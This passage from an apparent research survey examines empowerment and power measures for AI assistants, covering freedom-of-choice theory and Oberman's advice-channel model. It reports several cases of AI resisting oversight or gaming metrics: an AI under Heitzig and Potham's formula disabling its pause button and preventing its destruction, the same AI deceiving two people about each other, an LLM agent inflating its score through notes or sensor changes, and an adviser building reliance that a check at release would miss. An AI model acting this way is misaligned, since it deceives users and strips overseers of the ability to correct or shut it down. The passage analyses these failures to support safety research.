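The estimate of empowerment is also narrower than the definition. The program tries each of the bystander's possible first moves, has everyone move at random until three steps have passed, and calculates how much the first move reveals about where the bystander ends up. This estimate accounts for a box that is already in the way, but not for an assistant's readiness to block whatever the bystander does next.

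The clearest evidence comes from individual layouts, which the researchers picked because the bystander lost the most there. Two assistants obstructed the bystander although neither had been trained to get in anyone's way. One, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. The other moved boxes to make a narrow passage and then stood in it.

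*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* also proves a theorem about when actions that help the user but disempower a bystander add up to an overall loss for the bystander. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the random one, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander loses at least 2 bits, so if the assistant's other actions restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander is worse off overall. The theorem is close to simple addition, and it can't be used to predict how often an assistant will take such actions.

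### What joint empowerment costs the user

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 110 further layouts, where a person had to pick up a key before reaching a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding joint empowerment instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

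Across the 106 layouts, the bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly. The assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

Another weakness of adding up bits is that the sum is the same whether two people have 2 bits each or one has 4 and the other none. The assistant therefore has no reason to prefer the first arrangement.

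### Groups that maximise their own or each other's empowerment

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (April 2026) models groups of agents without an assistant. Each agent maximises either its own empowerment or that of another agent it has been assigned. An agent's calculation treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its own.

The first experiment joined the tips of two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon. As with the single pendulum, empowerment is highest when a pendulum stands upright. Each agent first maximised its own empowerment. If one had a much stronger motor, it usually stood up and held the weaker one down through the tendon. If their motors were similar, both could stand up together, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment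 instead, the left one could stand up even though its motor was too weak to lift it unaided.

The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents, each pulled towards the average direction of its neighbours. With no other motive, they all ended up heading the same way, and each lost most of its ability to choose a direction. When each agent maximised its empowerment over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher than in the ordinary flock.

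The researchers then had 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximise the empowerment of the remaining one, the "leader". The leader's empowerment rose, but the other 99 lost their own freedom of direction as they lined up with one another while the leader moved against them. An objective that serves one agent can thus produce a very unequal group without any conflict between its members.

### Power as the number of goals a person can reach

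*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure in which inequality lowers the total. The measure also handles the scrambled panel of buttons, but it needs a list of possible goals.

The first part of the formula is the ability of person h to reach one goal g from state s:

$$C_h^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

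Here s′ is the next state, and γ_h is a number below 1 that makes slower routes count for less. If the world reaches its last state before it reaches the goal, C is zero. The average uses a model of how this person would act if they wanted g, including their mistakes and false beliefs. The AI doesn't have to guess which goal the person really has.

The second part combines the goals into the person's power, in bits:

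$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment in a predictable world. The exponent ζ is above 1, which penalises unreliability, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Suppose a person can toss either of two fair coins, and each coin has two possible results that the other can't produce. Their empowerment is 1 bit, because choosing a coin rules out two of the four results. They can reach each result with a probability of at most 0.5, so with ζ = 2 their power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

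If only the panel's eight results count as goals, a user who knows the wiring has 3 bits of power. A user who has to guess has a 1/8 chance of reaching each goal, which gives log₂(8 × (1/8)²) = −3 bits.

### An equal split and a larger total

The third part combines the people:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter ξ > 0 sets how strongly P penalizes inequality. Take two people and let ξ be 1. If each has 2 bits, then P = −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. If one has 1 bit and the other has 4, the total rises from 4 bits to 5, but P falls to −log₂(½ + 1/16) = 0.83. The AI therefore prefers the equal split. It would do so even if the second person had a thousand bits, because P stays below 1 as long as the first person has only 1 bit.

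With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person can make up for someone's fall from 1 bit to 0. Heitzig and Potham prove a general version, which holds when no more than 2^ξ − 1 other people gain. The protection therefore weakens as the population grows. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so P is −0.58. If one drops to 0 and the other two rise to 3 bits, P rises to −0.32, so the AI would accept the trade. Ruling out such trades in a town of 1,000 people would require a ξ of about 10, and P would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

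The last part covers time and risk:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

The sum is over future steps, with later steps weighted less, and the average is over possible futures. Periods of low power and unlucky outcomes count heavily, just as people with low power do in P. For a single step with η and ρ equal to 1, an even chance of 1 bit or 4 bits averages 2.5 bits but gives an L of only 1.83, so the AI would prefer 2 bits for certain.

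It then maximises L "softly", choosing better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the value of L that the action leads to, adjusted for risk. If β is 5, an action worth 1 bit more is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power and don't want the AI to push it to an extreme. But this means the AI will sometimes take an action it calculates to be worse, even a very harmful one.

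### Why the formula has this shape

Heitzig and Potham start from properties that they think a measure of power should have, then prove which formulas satisfy them:

- *A sum over goals.* A goal that is equally reachable in two situations shouldn't affect which of them gives the person more power, and adding an unreachable goal shouldn't change anything.
- *The exponent ζ.* A delay that reduces every C by the same factor shouldn't change how situations rank, which leaves only a power of C. The exponent has to be above 1 if reliable control is to count for more.
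- *The logarithm.* When a person faces two unrelated situations at once, their power in each should add up.
- *The sum over people.* Everyone should count in the same way, and an extra person with unlimited power shouldn't change the total. If moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must also raise the total, then with the same rule about delays, only the form 2^(−ξI) remains.

Other choices are less well justified. The properties allow several versions of C, and the one above is the easiest. For both time and risk, they allow three kinds of formula, which ignore variation, reward it or penalise it. Heitzig and Potham choose to penalise it. The proofs also don't fix γ, ξ, η, ρ or β, so whoever builds the AI has to decide how much inequality and risk should matter.

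### How the AI would treat commands

Suppose a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI decides in advance how many times the person must confirm a command. If any answer differs from the first, they start again, and every answer takes a step that multiplies C by 0.99. For each of the two goals, C is then

- 0.891 if the AI obeys at once,
- 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation,
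- 0.958 if it asks for two.

The AI therefore asks for confirmation once and then obeys. Heitzig and Potham (2025) had calculated two confirmations in an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, because they left out the discount for the final round of answers. The one-confirmation result assumes that the AI cares only about the person's present power. They expect an AI that also cares about later power to ask more often before doing something irreversible, because the person can't change their mind afterwards.

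They also prove that the AI would commit itself in advance to how it will respond, for instance by labelling its buttons truthfully. The proof covers one perfectly rational person, who can use the AI better if they know what it will do.

The AI would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with a long menu. In the model, the best number of options when ζ is 2 is e^b − 1, where b measures how reliably the person picks what they want. If b is 3, the AI offers 19 options, but the person gets the one they want only 53% of the time, so the menu still seems too long to be manageable. A higher ζ would make it shorter.

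### How the AI would treat its own shutdown

In the 2026 example, the AI has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. A person can reach 100 goals while the AI is running and 90 while it is not. A working pause button adds one more goal, because the person might want the AI paused. Heitzig and Potham find that the AI leaves the pause button working if the chance that the person will want the AI paused is below about 1 in 11 at each step, and disables the button if the chance is higher.

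A more useful AI would be less willing to let people pause it. If the person could reach only 50 goals without the AI, the limit under the same formula would be about 1%.

The AI is less likely to leave the destroy button working because destruction is permanent. In the example with 90 goals, it does so only if the chance of the button being used is below roughly 1 in 1,000 per step. Heitzig and Potham describe the general pattern as allowing pauses and preventing destruction. Preventing destruction is a serious defect when people want to replace a faulty AI, and a fault in the AI's model of the world could make it overestimate how much people need it.

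### Predictions with less support

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper works through an unwelcome prediction, in which the AI gains by deceiving people about each other. Two people each have one goal, and each can insist or give way. If they know what to expect, one insists and is sure to succeed, while the other gives way and succeeds a third of the time. If the AI convinces each that the other will insist, both give way, and each succeeds 75% of the time. With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, the deception raises P from −3.32 to −1.83, so the AI prefers it.

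The formula doesn't always favour equal shares of money either. The 2025 paper proves that the AI splits a resource equally between two people if each person's power in bits rises in proportion to what they receive, or more slowly. But if power rises with the square of the amount, splitting one unit equally gives each person 0.25 bits and P is −0.75. Giving it all to one person raises P to −0.58, so the AI leaves the other with nothing.

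The support for these predictions varies:

| Predicted behaviour | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Limits menus, asks for confirmation, makes commitments | Proofs and calculations for one person in very simple worlds |
| Allows pauses and prevents destruction | Calculation for one person, with six possible states of the AI and its buttons |
| Splits resources equally | Proof for two people, under the condition above |
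| Deceives people about each other | One worked example with two people |
| Opens a locked door for a person | Simulation with one person |
| Follows social norms, teaches skills, settles conflicts fairly | Conjecture |

In the 2025 paper's simulation, a robot shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because the grid had only one person, the simulation could not test how the formula handles inequality. The 2026 paper does not simulate the whole method, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for ways to make it fail.

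## Does the number of options track what matters about them?

In a predictable world, empowerment depends only on how many outcomes an agent can reach and tell apart, not on how valuable they are. A room with eight exits, each leading to a different empty field, gives the agent 3 bits of empowerment. A room with two exits, one to a field and one to a hospital, gives it 1 bit, but an injured person would choose the second room. Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice.

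### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus, or sets of options, by the freedom they give a person. They proposed three axioms, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates in this form:

- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, does not change how they rank.
- *Strict monotonicity.* A menu of two options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
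- *Anonymity.* All menus with a single option give the same freedom.

Counting the options is the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms. Take four jobs: teacher, nurse, baker and pilot. Anonymity makes {teacher} tie with {baker}. Independence lets us add "nurse" to both, so {teacher, nurse} ties with {baker, nurse}. In the same way, {nurse} ties with {pilot}, and adding "baker" to both makes {baker, nurse} tie with {baker, pilot}. All menus of two therefore tie, and strict monotonicity ranks them above any menu of one. The same steps work for larger menus. Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle".

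In a predictable world, empowerment ranks states by the number of outcomes the agent can reach. It also satisfies anonymity, meaning that the score doesn't depend on what those outcomes are. A state with only one reachable outcome scores 0 bits, whether that outcome is a charging dock or the bottom of a cliff.

The anonymity axiom fails when the worth of the options matters. In an example Foster bases on the economist Amartya Sen's work, one menu contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting ranks them equally. Foster also shows that relaxing the other two axioms still produces rankings that ignore quality. If adding an option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, the only possible rankings are counting and treating all menus as equal. If the ranking of two menus also has to hold when the same option is added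 to both, but not when a shared option is removed, it may count options up to some limit and ignore the rest.

Strict monotonicity has its own weakness, because it assumes that the person who has the menu also makes the choice. Foster points out that if a mortal enemy chooses from the menu, more options can only do harm. Similarly, each dangerous action available to an AI agent raises its empowerment but also gives another option to any attacker who takes over the agent.

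But there is a case for anonymity. Someone with a single option has no choice, however good the option is, and Pattanaik and Xu were interested in the value of freedom for its own sake. Many people seem to think of freedom this way. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of options in questions about health care. When asked which menu gave more freedom, most people answered as if they were counting options. When asked which was better overall, their answers most often fit rules that consider quality, although they still preferred the freer menu in 48% of the cases where its best option was no better than the other menu's. Empowerment may therefore measure an agent's freedom fairly well but be poor evidence that the agent has kept the options worth having.

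### Options for tastes that a person may have later

An alternative to counting options is to judge a menu by its best option alone. Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who chooses to become a civil engineer. Under this rule, she would be no worse off if every other career were closed to her. A compromise is to rank one menu above another only if it has at least as many options and its best option is at least as good. With five options in a strict order of preference, this compromise leaves about 10% of comparisons undecided.

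The best-option rule assumes that Jill knows what she will want. In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave an account of flexibility in which extra options are valuable because people are unsure of their future tastes. Kenneth Arrow later applied the idea to freedom by giving each possible taste a probability. The value of menu M is then

$$V(M)=\sum_i p_i\,\max_{x\in M}u_i(x)$$

where pᵢ is the probability of taste i, and uᵢ(x) is the worth of option x to someone with that taste.

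A traveller is equally likely to want a quiet dinner or a lively bar this evening. The right kind of place is worth 10 to them, and the wrong kind is worth nothing. One street has ten quiet restaurants, and another has one quiet restaurant and one bar.

| Way of scoring the street | Ten quiet restaurants | One restaurant, one bar |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 10 | 2 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 3.32 | 1.00 |
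| Sum of each option's average worth | 50 | 10 |
| Best single option, on average | 5 | 5 |
| Kreps and Arrow: best option for each taste, averaged | 5 | 10 |

Only the last method ranks the street that suits both moods highest. The third row is a weighted count, which Foster raises as a possible extension of Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. It would add nothing for worthless options, but it still raises the first street's score for having ten versions of the same thing.

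Counting options is a special case of Arrow's method. Foster notes that the two can give the same ranking if every possible order of preference is equally likely, so counting is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about future tastes. The bound on average reward in *The Geometry of Empowerment* rests on a similar assumption, because it treats all states alike. Ji and colleagues show that without this assumption, the guaranteed reward is proportional to √λ, where λ is the variance of the reward in the direction where it varies least. If λ falls from 1 to 0.01, the guarantee falls to a tenth, and if λ is 0, there is no guarantee.

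Kreps's approach requires someone to specify which tastes are possible. *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities* (Nehring and Puppe, 1999) builds on a result of Kreps's to develop a general framework of this kind, which uses several possible preferences to represent a ranking of menus. Foster avoids the probabilities by ranking one menu above another only if its best option is at least as good for every taste and better for some. For example, a film fan might want dancing without fights on some evenings and fights without dancing on others. A menu of the most dance-heavy film and the most fight-heavy one is then better than a menu of two mixed films. But this rule leaves many pairs of menus unranked, and if every order of preference is possible, one menu ranks above another only if it contains all the other's options and at least one more.

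### Adding freedom to worth

Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, keeps worth and freedom as separate terms. The setting is a policy maker who has to choose between institutions without knowing what people want. From a set of axioms about the policy maker's preferences, Rommeswinkel derives the value of an institution:

$$V=\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}[v_i(O_i)]+I(S_i;O_i)\Big)$$

The first term is the average value the policy maker assigns to what happens to person i. The second is the mutual information between the person's strategy Sᵢ and the outcome Oᵢ. This information depends on how often people actually choose each strategy, so it resembles effective empowerment.

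Rommeswinkel illustrates this with the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. Black passengers could legally refuse to give up their seats to white passengers, but those who refused faced arrest. If refusal always led to arrest and one passenger in a hundred refused, the choice would have a potential empowerment of 1 bit and an effective empowerment of 0.08 bits. The lower figure is closer to the freedom passengers really had.

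People rarely choose terrible options, so their behaviour gives some indirect evidence of what the options are worth, but this evidence is ambiguous. If 99 people in a hundred take an excellent option and one takes a mediocre alternative, effective empowerment is also 0.08 bits, and only the separate term for worth distinguishes this case from the bus example.

### One outcome or two?

Counting outcomes requires first deciding which ones are different. Rommeswinkel treats this as a normative question for the policy maker. In the calculation of empowerment, the sensor determines which outcomes are treated as different.

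If an agent can open or shut a door and its sensor reports only "open" or "shut", it has 1 bit of empowerment. If a finer sensor also distinguishes half-open from fully open, and the agent can choose between those positions, its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, although it can do nothing with the door that it couldn't do before. If a draught instead moves the open door to one of those positions at random, empowerment stays at 1 bit, because H(O) and H(O | A) rise by the same amount. Splitting an outcome in two therefore raises empowerment only when the agent controls which of the two occurs.

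Rounding can have a similar effect. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has no empowerment over one step. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit. This difference is real if the agent's sensor rounds this way, but it is an artifact of the calculation if a researcher rounded the numbers for convenience.

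A very detailed sensor can make the measure useless. Suppose the agent on the grid also senses every action it has taken. Each of the 25 two-step action sequences then produces a different observation, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits in the open, in a corner and even with a broken motor. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-knowing, all-powerful agent sees no difference between states. Invalid tool calls raised the score in the customer-service tests in much the same way, since each produced its own error message.

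### Large scores from tiny movements

Ji and colleagues prove that in a continuous world without noise, empowerment can be infinite even when the outcomes are practically identical. In their construction, an agent has K skills, each leading straight to a different end state. A later observation, made at a random time, still shows the starting state with probability 1 − γ, so the agent's empowerment is γ log₂ K.

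If all the end states lie within a distance ε of a single point, and the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With γ at 0.95 and ε at 1 millimetre, 1,024 end states give 9.5 bits and about a million give 19 bits. In both cases, choosing the best skill over the worst gains the agent at most 0.0019 units of reward.

Adding noise limits the score, but the researcher then has to decide how small a movement should count. If a robot's movements spread its position with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the formula for a single direction gives 6.64 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 millimetres, and 0.007 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres.

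Researchers can also leave whole variables out of the score. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues do this because an agent might otherwise gain empowerment from "controllable but meaningless variables". In Crafter, they counted only the inventory and deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst, since control over those would include the ability to make oneself ill. If health had ten levels, an agent that could set its health to any of them would have 3.32 bits of empowerment, nearly all of it from levels below full health.

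Leaving out health was sensible, but that choice and the choice to count possessions were both judgements about what is good for the agent. The choice of variables can also determine what an agent does. The robot, for example, sought out the ball only when nothing but the ball's position counted. Choosing variables is a mild form of goal-setting, in which the designer specifies what the agent should be able to change but not how to change it. This takes much less work than writing a reward for every task, but it gives the agent no reason to protect anything the designer left out, so a gripper scored only on where the cubes are can scratch the table without lowering its score.

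### Options the agent doesn't know about

Even with the right variables, an agent can count only the options in its model. If it mistakes an unlocked door for part of the wall, it doesn't count the options behind it.

A low empowerment score can come from the agent's ignorance or from real noise. With two buttons and two lamps, an agent has 0.53 bits of empowerment if the wrong lamp lights 10% of the time. Suppose instead that the wiring is reliable but may be reversed, and that the agent is 90% sure it is normal. Averaged over both possibilities, the wrong lamp again lights 10% of the time, so the agent again calculates 0.53 bits. This agent can raise its score to 1 bit by pressing a button and seeing which lamp lights, whereas the first agent needs the wiring repaired.

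A monitor that knows more than the agent could tell these cases apart by comparing the agent's estimate of its empowerment with the empowerment the agent would have if it knew the current state. The difference is 0.47 bits for the agent that is unsure of the wiring and zero for the one with the faulty lamps.

Too little data can instead make an estimate too high. A robot with a broken motor and a very fine sensor that jitters at random has zero empowerment. But if researchers try each of its 25 action sequences once, they will probably get 25 different readings and conclude that it has 4.64 bits of empowerment. Repeating each sequence would expose the mistake.

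### Training an agent to score well

Flaws like these become more serious when training rewards an agent for a high score, because training can favour behaviour that exploits them. For example, the walking robot that raised its score with tiny movements had skills that were trained together with the classifier that identifies them. If the robot moves slightly differently for each skill and the classifier learns to recognise the differences, the score rises even if no skill takes the robot anywhere.

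Ji and colleagues' main defence was to limit the classifier. It scores a match between a skill z and a movement from state s to state s₊ as

$$f(s,s_+,z)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,z\cdot\big(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s)\big)$$

Here φ is a learned description of a state as a list of numbers, and τ is fixed at 0.1. Each skill corresponds to a direction and scores high only if the description moves far in that direction. A more flexible classifier made training less stable and the behaviour worse. But even the limited classifier did not prevent the tiny movements when it also took the skill's starting state into account. Leaving out the starting state solved the problem for the walking robot but caused a different failure in Crafter, where the original version worked best.

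An agent that can change its own sensors has another way to raise its score. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated evolution selected an agent's sensors to maximise its empowerment. The researchers had to add a small penalty for each sensor to avoid degenerate solutions.

Agents built on language models would have an easier method, because they can write. Suppose a monitor's observations include a file in which the agent keeps notes. A note of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry up to 199 bits, while control over ten switches provides 10 bits. An agent trained to keep its empowerment high could do so with the notes alone, even as it lost the ability to undo its changes to everything else.

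### Possible remedies

Weighting outcomes by their worth would remove the reward for filling a file with arbitrary notes, but only if someone had thought to give such notes no weight. Arrow's formula also handles the robot's tiny movements, because a hundred nearly identical positions satisfy any taste no better than one does. But the formula requires a list of possible tastes, just as Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power requires a list of goals.

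Coarser descriptions require less information about what people want. One rule that Ferreira and colleagues tested counts an extra option only if it is not similar to one already on the menu, so the ten quiet restaurants would count as one. But a coarse description can hide a difference that matters. A monitor that records only the names of a company's files will treat an intact file and an overwritten one as the same outcome.

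Ji and colleagues also checked their scores against separate measures of behaviour, such as how close the robot got to the ball and how many achievements the agent unlocked in Crafter. They measured the walking robot's distance from the centre of the arena, where empowerment should in theory be highest. This tests whether the robot is maximising empowerment, but not whether doing so is useful. Crafter's achievements are better evidence of usefulness because the game defines them independently of empowerment.

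For an agent that reorganises files, a comparable check would be to occasionally ask it to restore a particular file. Each test covers only one option, and someone must choose which files are important enough to test. But an agent that has permanently deleted the file will fail, however many bits of empowerment it has left.

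## Can control be lost while every option remains?

Suppose a person has a panel of eight buttons, each with a different result, and always presses the one an adviser names. The person's potential empowerment is 3 bits because they could press any of the buttons, but the adviser determines every outcome.

Watching the person may not reveal the loss of control. If the adviser names all eight buttons equally often, the mutual information between the person's presses and the results is also 3 bits, so a simple estimate of effective empowerment is at its maximum. The loss shows up only if the observer takes the advice into account. Anyone who has heard the advice already knows the result, so seeing the press adds 0 bits.

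### An adviser that can only talk

One old proposal for making AI safe is "boxing", which in its simplest form means letting the system only answer questions. People would always be free to ignore the answers. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) objects that this freedom describes a single exchange, whereas over a long relationship people can form a habit of following advice. For example, someone finds an assistant's driving directions reliable and stops checking them, and a year later they can't work out the route alone.

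In Oberman's model, the person does what the adviser says with probability ε and otherwise acts as they would have done anyway. Each message m can change ε:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η.

Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this situation:

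- It should not depend on a probability distribution over goals, because the person has particular goals.
- It should track the ability to make outcomes different, whatever the value of the outcomes already within reach.
- It should be zero if the adviser's messages have no effect, and should match the power of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
- It should allow a subtraction, so that a single number gives the gap between what the person could originally attain and what they attain now.

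POWER fails the first two conditions. Empowerment fails the last, because you can't tell from a loss in bits whether the person can still get what they want.

Oberman uses separate measures for the two sides. The person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

where x is the current situation, u is a set of goals, π is the person's plan, σ is the adviser's choice of messages, and V is the total value the person receives. The adviser's power is the furthest it can shift the course of events from what the person would have done without it. Destructive influence counts as much as helpful influence, since this measure is meant to assess a threat.

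Suppose the result of button 5 is worth 1 to the person at the panel and the other results are worth nothing. If the person follows the adviser 90% of the time, the adviser can change what they do in 90% of presses, so they can guarantee only 0.1 per press on average. If they always follow the adviser, they can guarantee nothing, although all eight buttons still work.

### More influence, less that the person can guarantee

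Oberman proves that as ε rises, the value the person can guarantee never increases, whatever their goals, and the adviser's power never decreases. This is because a more influential adviser can imitate a less influential one, and so can do at least as much harm. For example, an adviser whom the person follows 60% of the time can reproduce the effect of one they follow 30% of the time by sending the less influential adviser's messages half the time and otherwise recommending what the person would have done anyway.

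This requires the adviser to be able to recommend anything the person could do. Oberman calls this the "echo" assumption, and it is realistic for a language model. A more restrictive assumption is that a person who doesn't follow the advice chooses independently of it. People often use advice to make a different plan. A driver might infer from a recommended detour that there is traffic ahead, then choose another way around it. Oberman's proof doesn't establish that the guarantee for such a person falls steadily as ε rises, though the guarantee still falls to the same level when ε reaches 1.

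A little influence can also lead to a large loss over a long period. If each step is worth at most 1 and counts for γ times as much as the one before, the loss in guaranteed value is at most ε/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.9 and ε is only 0.05, this limit is 5, half of the largest possible total, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

### When building reliance pays

An adviser trained to win approval may have a reason to increase ε. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser rate the same answer more highly, so its reward per round includes an extra αε. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and costs the adviser c in immediate approval. If reliance doesn't fade, building it pays when

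$$\gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta+c}$$

When α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is 0.909. If γ is 0.95, the best policy for the adviser is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the adviser about 47% of the time, and then simply answer. If γ is 0.99, the best policy is to keep building reliance until the person follows the adviser at least 90% of the time.

Short sessions remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance if the person's reliance returns to zero between them. In a 16-round session, the first reliance-building message reduces the adviser's reward by 0.1 and adds 0.102 through later approval. In a 15-round session it adds only 0.097, so the adviser never sends one. Nobody measured the inputs to this calculation, so it gives no reason to limit real conversations to 15 rounds. It does show that the same model, with the same reward, can have an incentive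 to build reliance in one deployment and not in another.

A safety check made only at release would miss this. A tester might confirm that users hardly follow the adviser at first, and that no single message can change their behaviour by more than the current ε. Every later message would also pass the second test, because the limit grows with ε. Oberman proves that a check of the initial ε cannot guarantee a useful limit on the eventual loss unless it accounts for how far ahead the adviser plans.

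A permanent cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, but it can't undo earlier steering. Suppose an adviser keeps recommending a step into a bad situation that nobody can leave. If the person has only a 5% chance of following each recommendation, the chance that they have stayed out of that situation after 50 recommendations is about 8%.

Oberman also argues that "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". If an adviser always names the button the person would have chosen, the person gets what they want every time, but their guarantee is still 1 − ε. This reflects a republican idea of freedom, in which being in someone's power is a loss even if that power is never used. By this standard, a patient who trusts an excellent doctor has also lost power, so a fall in the guarantee is evidence of exposure to harm, not of harm itself.

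### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people rely on Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. The definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, then submit a draft that misstates their position. Under this definition, they are disempowered even though they could have written the comment themselves.

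On this definition, the person at the panel loses nothing if the adviser's choices fit their values, whereas Oberman's measure shows a loss. Sharma and colleagues also don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. In their sense, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

Their sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk. A tool called Clio grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so that the researchers didn't have to read private messages. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

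| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality, as when the AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements, as when the user hands over moral decisions | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions, as when the user hands over personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of *potential* disempowerment, because the researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a user valued or did next. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs involving actions in 0.018%, and none involving value judgements. They think these figures are probably too low, since people may not come back to tell Claude about their regrets.

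The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Although nobody had taken away any of their options, users usually asked for the answers they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted them with little resistance.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing subjects than as exact counts.

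A separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated offers some support for Oberman's assumption about approval. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. These ratings don't show that reliance itself raises approval, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. Potential disempowerment also became more common in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the models, the users or a change in who left ratings.

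The main limitation for measuring control is that they analysed each conversation separately. One transcript from the person at the panel would show them asking for advice and pressing the recommended button, which is also what sensible use of an adviser looks like. Only a series of transcripts could show that the person never chooses differently.

### Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment

Abel and colleagues define *plasticity*, a counterpart to empowerment, as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They measure it with a generalised form of directed information from observations to actions.

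"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. For the person at the panel, the adviser is part of the environment, so the person's plasticity towards the adviser is the adviser's influence over them.

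The table compares four people at the panel, with an adviser who names each button equally often. Values are in bits per press, and effective empowerment here counts only the information a press adds once the advice is known.

| How the person chooses | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment | Plasticity towards the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Follows it half the time, otherwise presses at random | 3 | 2.22 | 0.78 |
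| Always presses at random | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always presses button 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike either kind of empowerment, plasticity distinguishes the person who always follows the advice from the one who has made up their mind. Effective empowerment is highest for the person who presses at random, so the highest score doesn't mean that person is getting what they want.

In every row, effective empowerment and plasticity add up to no more than 3 bits. Abel and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. For a run of n steps it amounts to

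$$\mathfrak{E}+\mathfrak{P}\;\le\; n\log_2\min(|\mathcal{A}|,|\mathcal{O}|)$$

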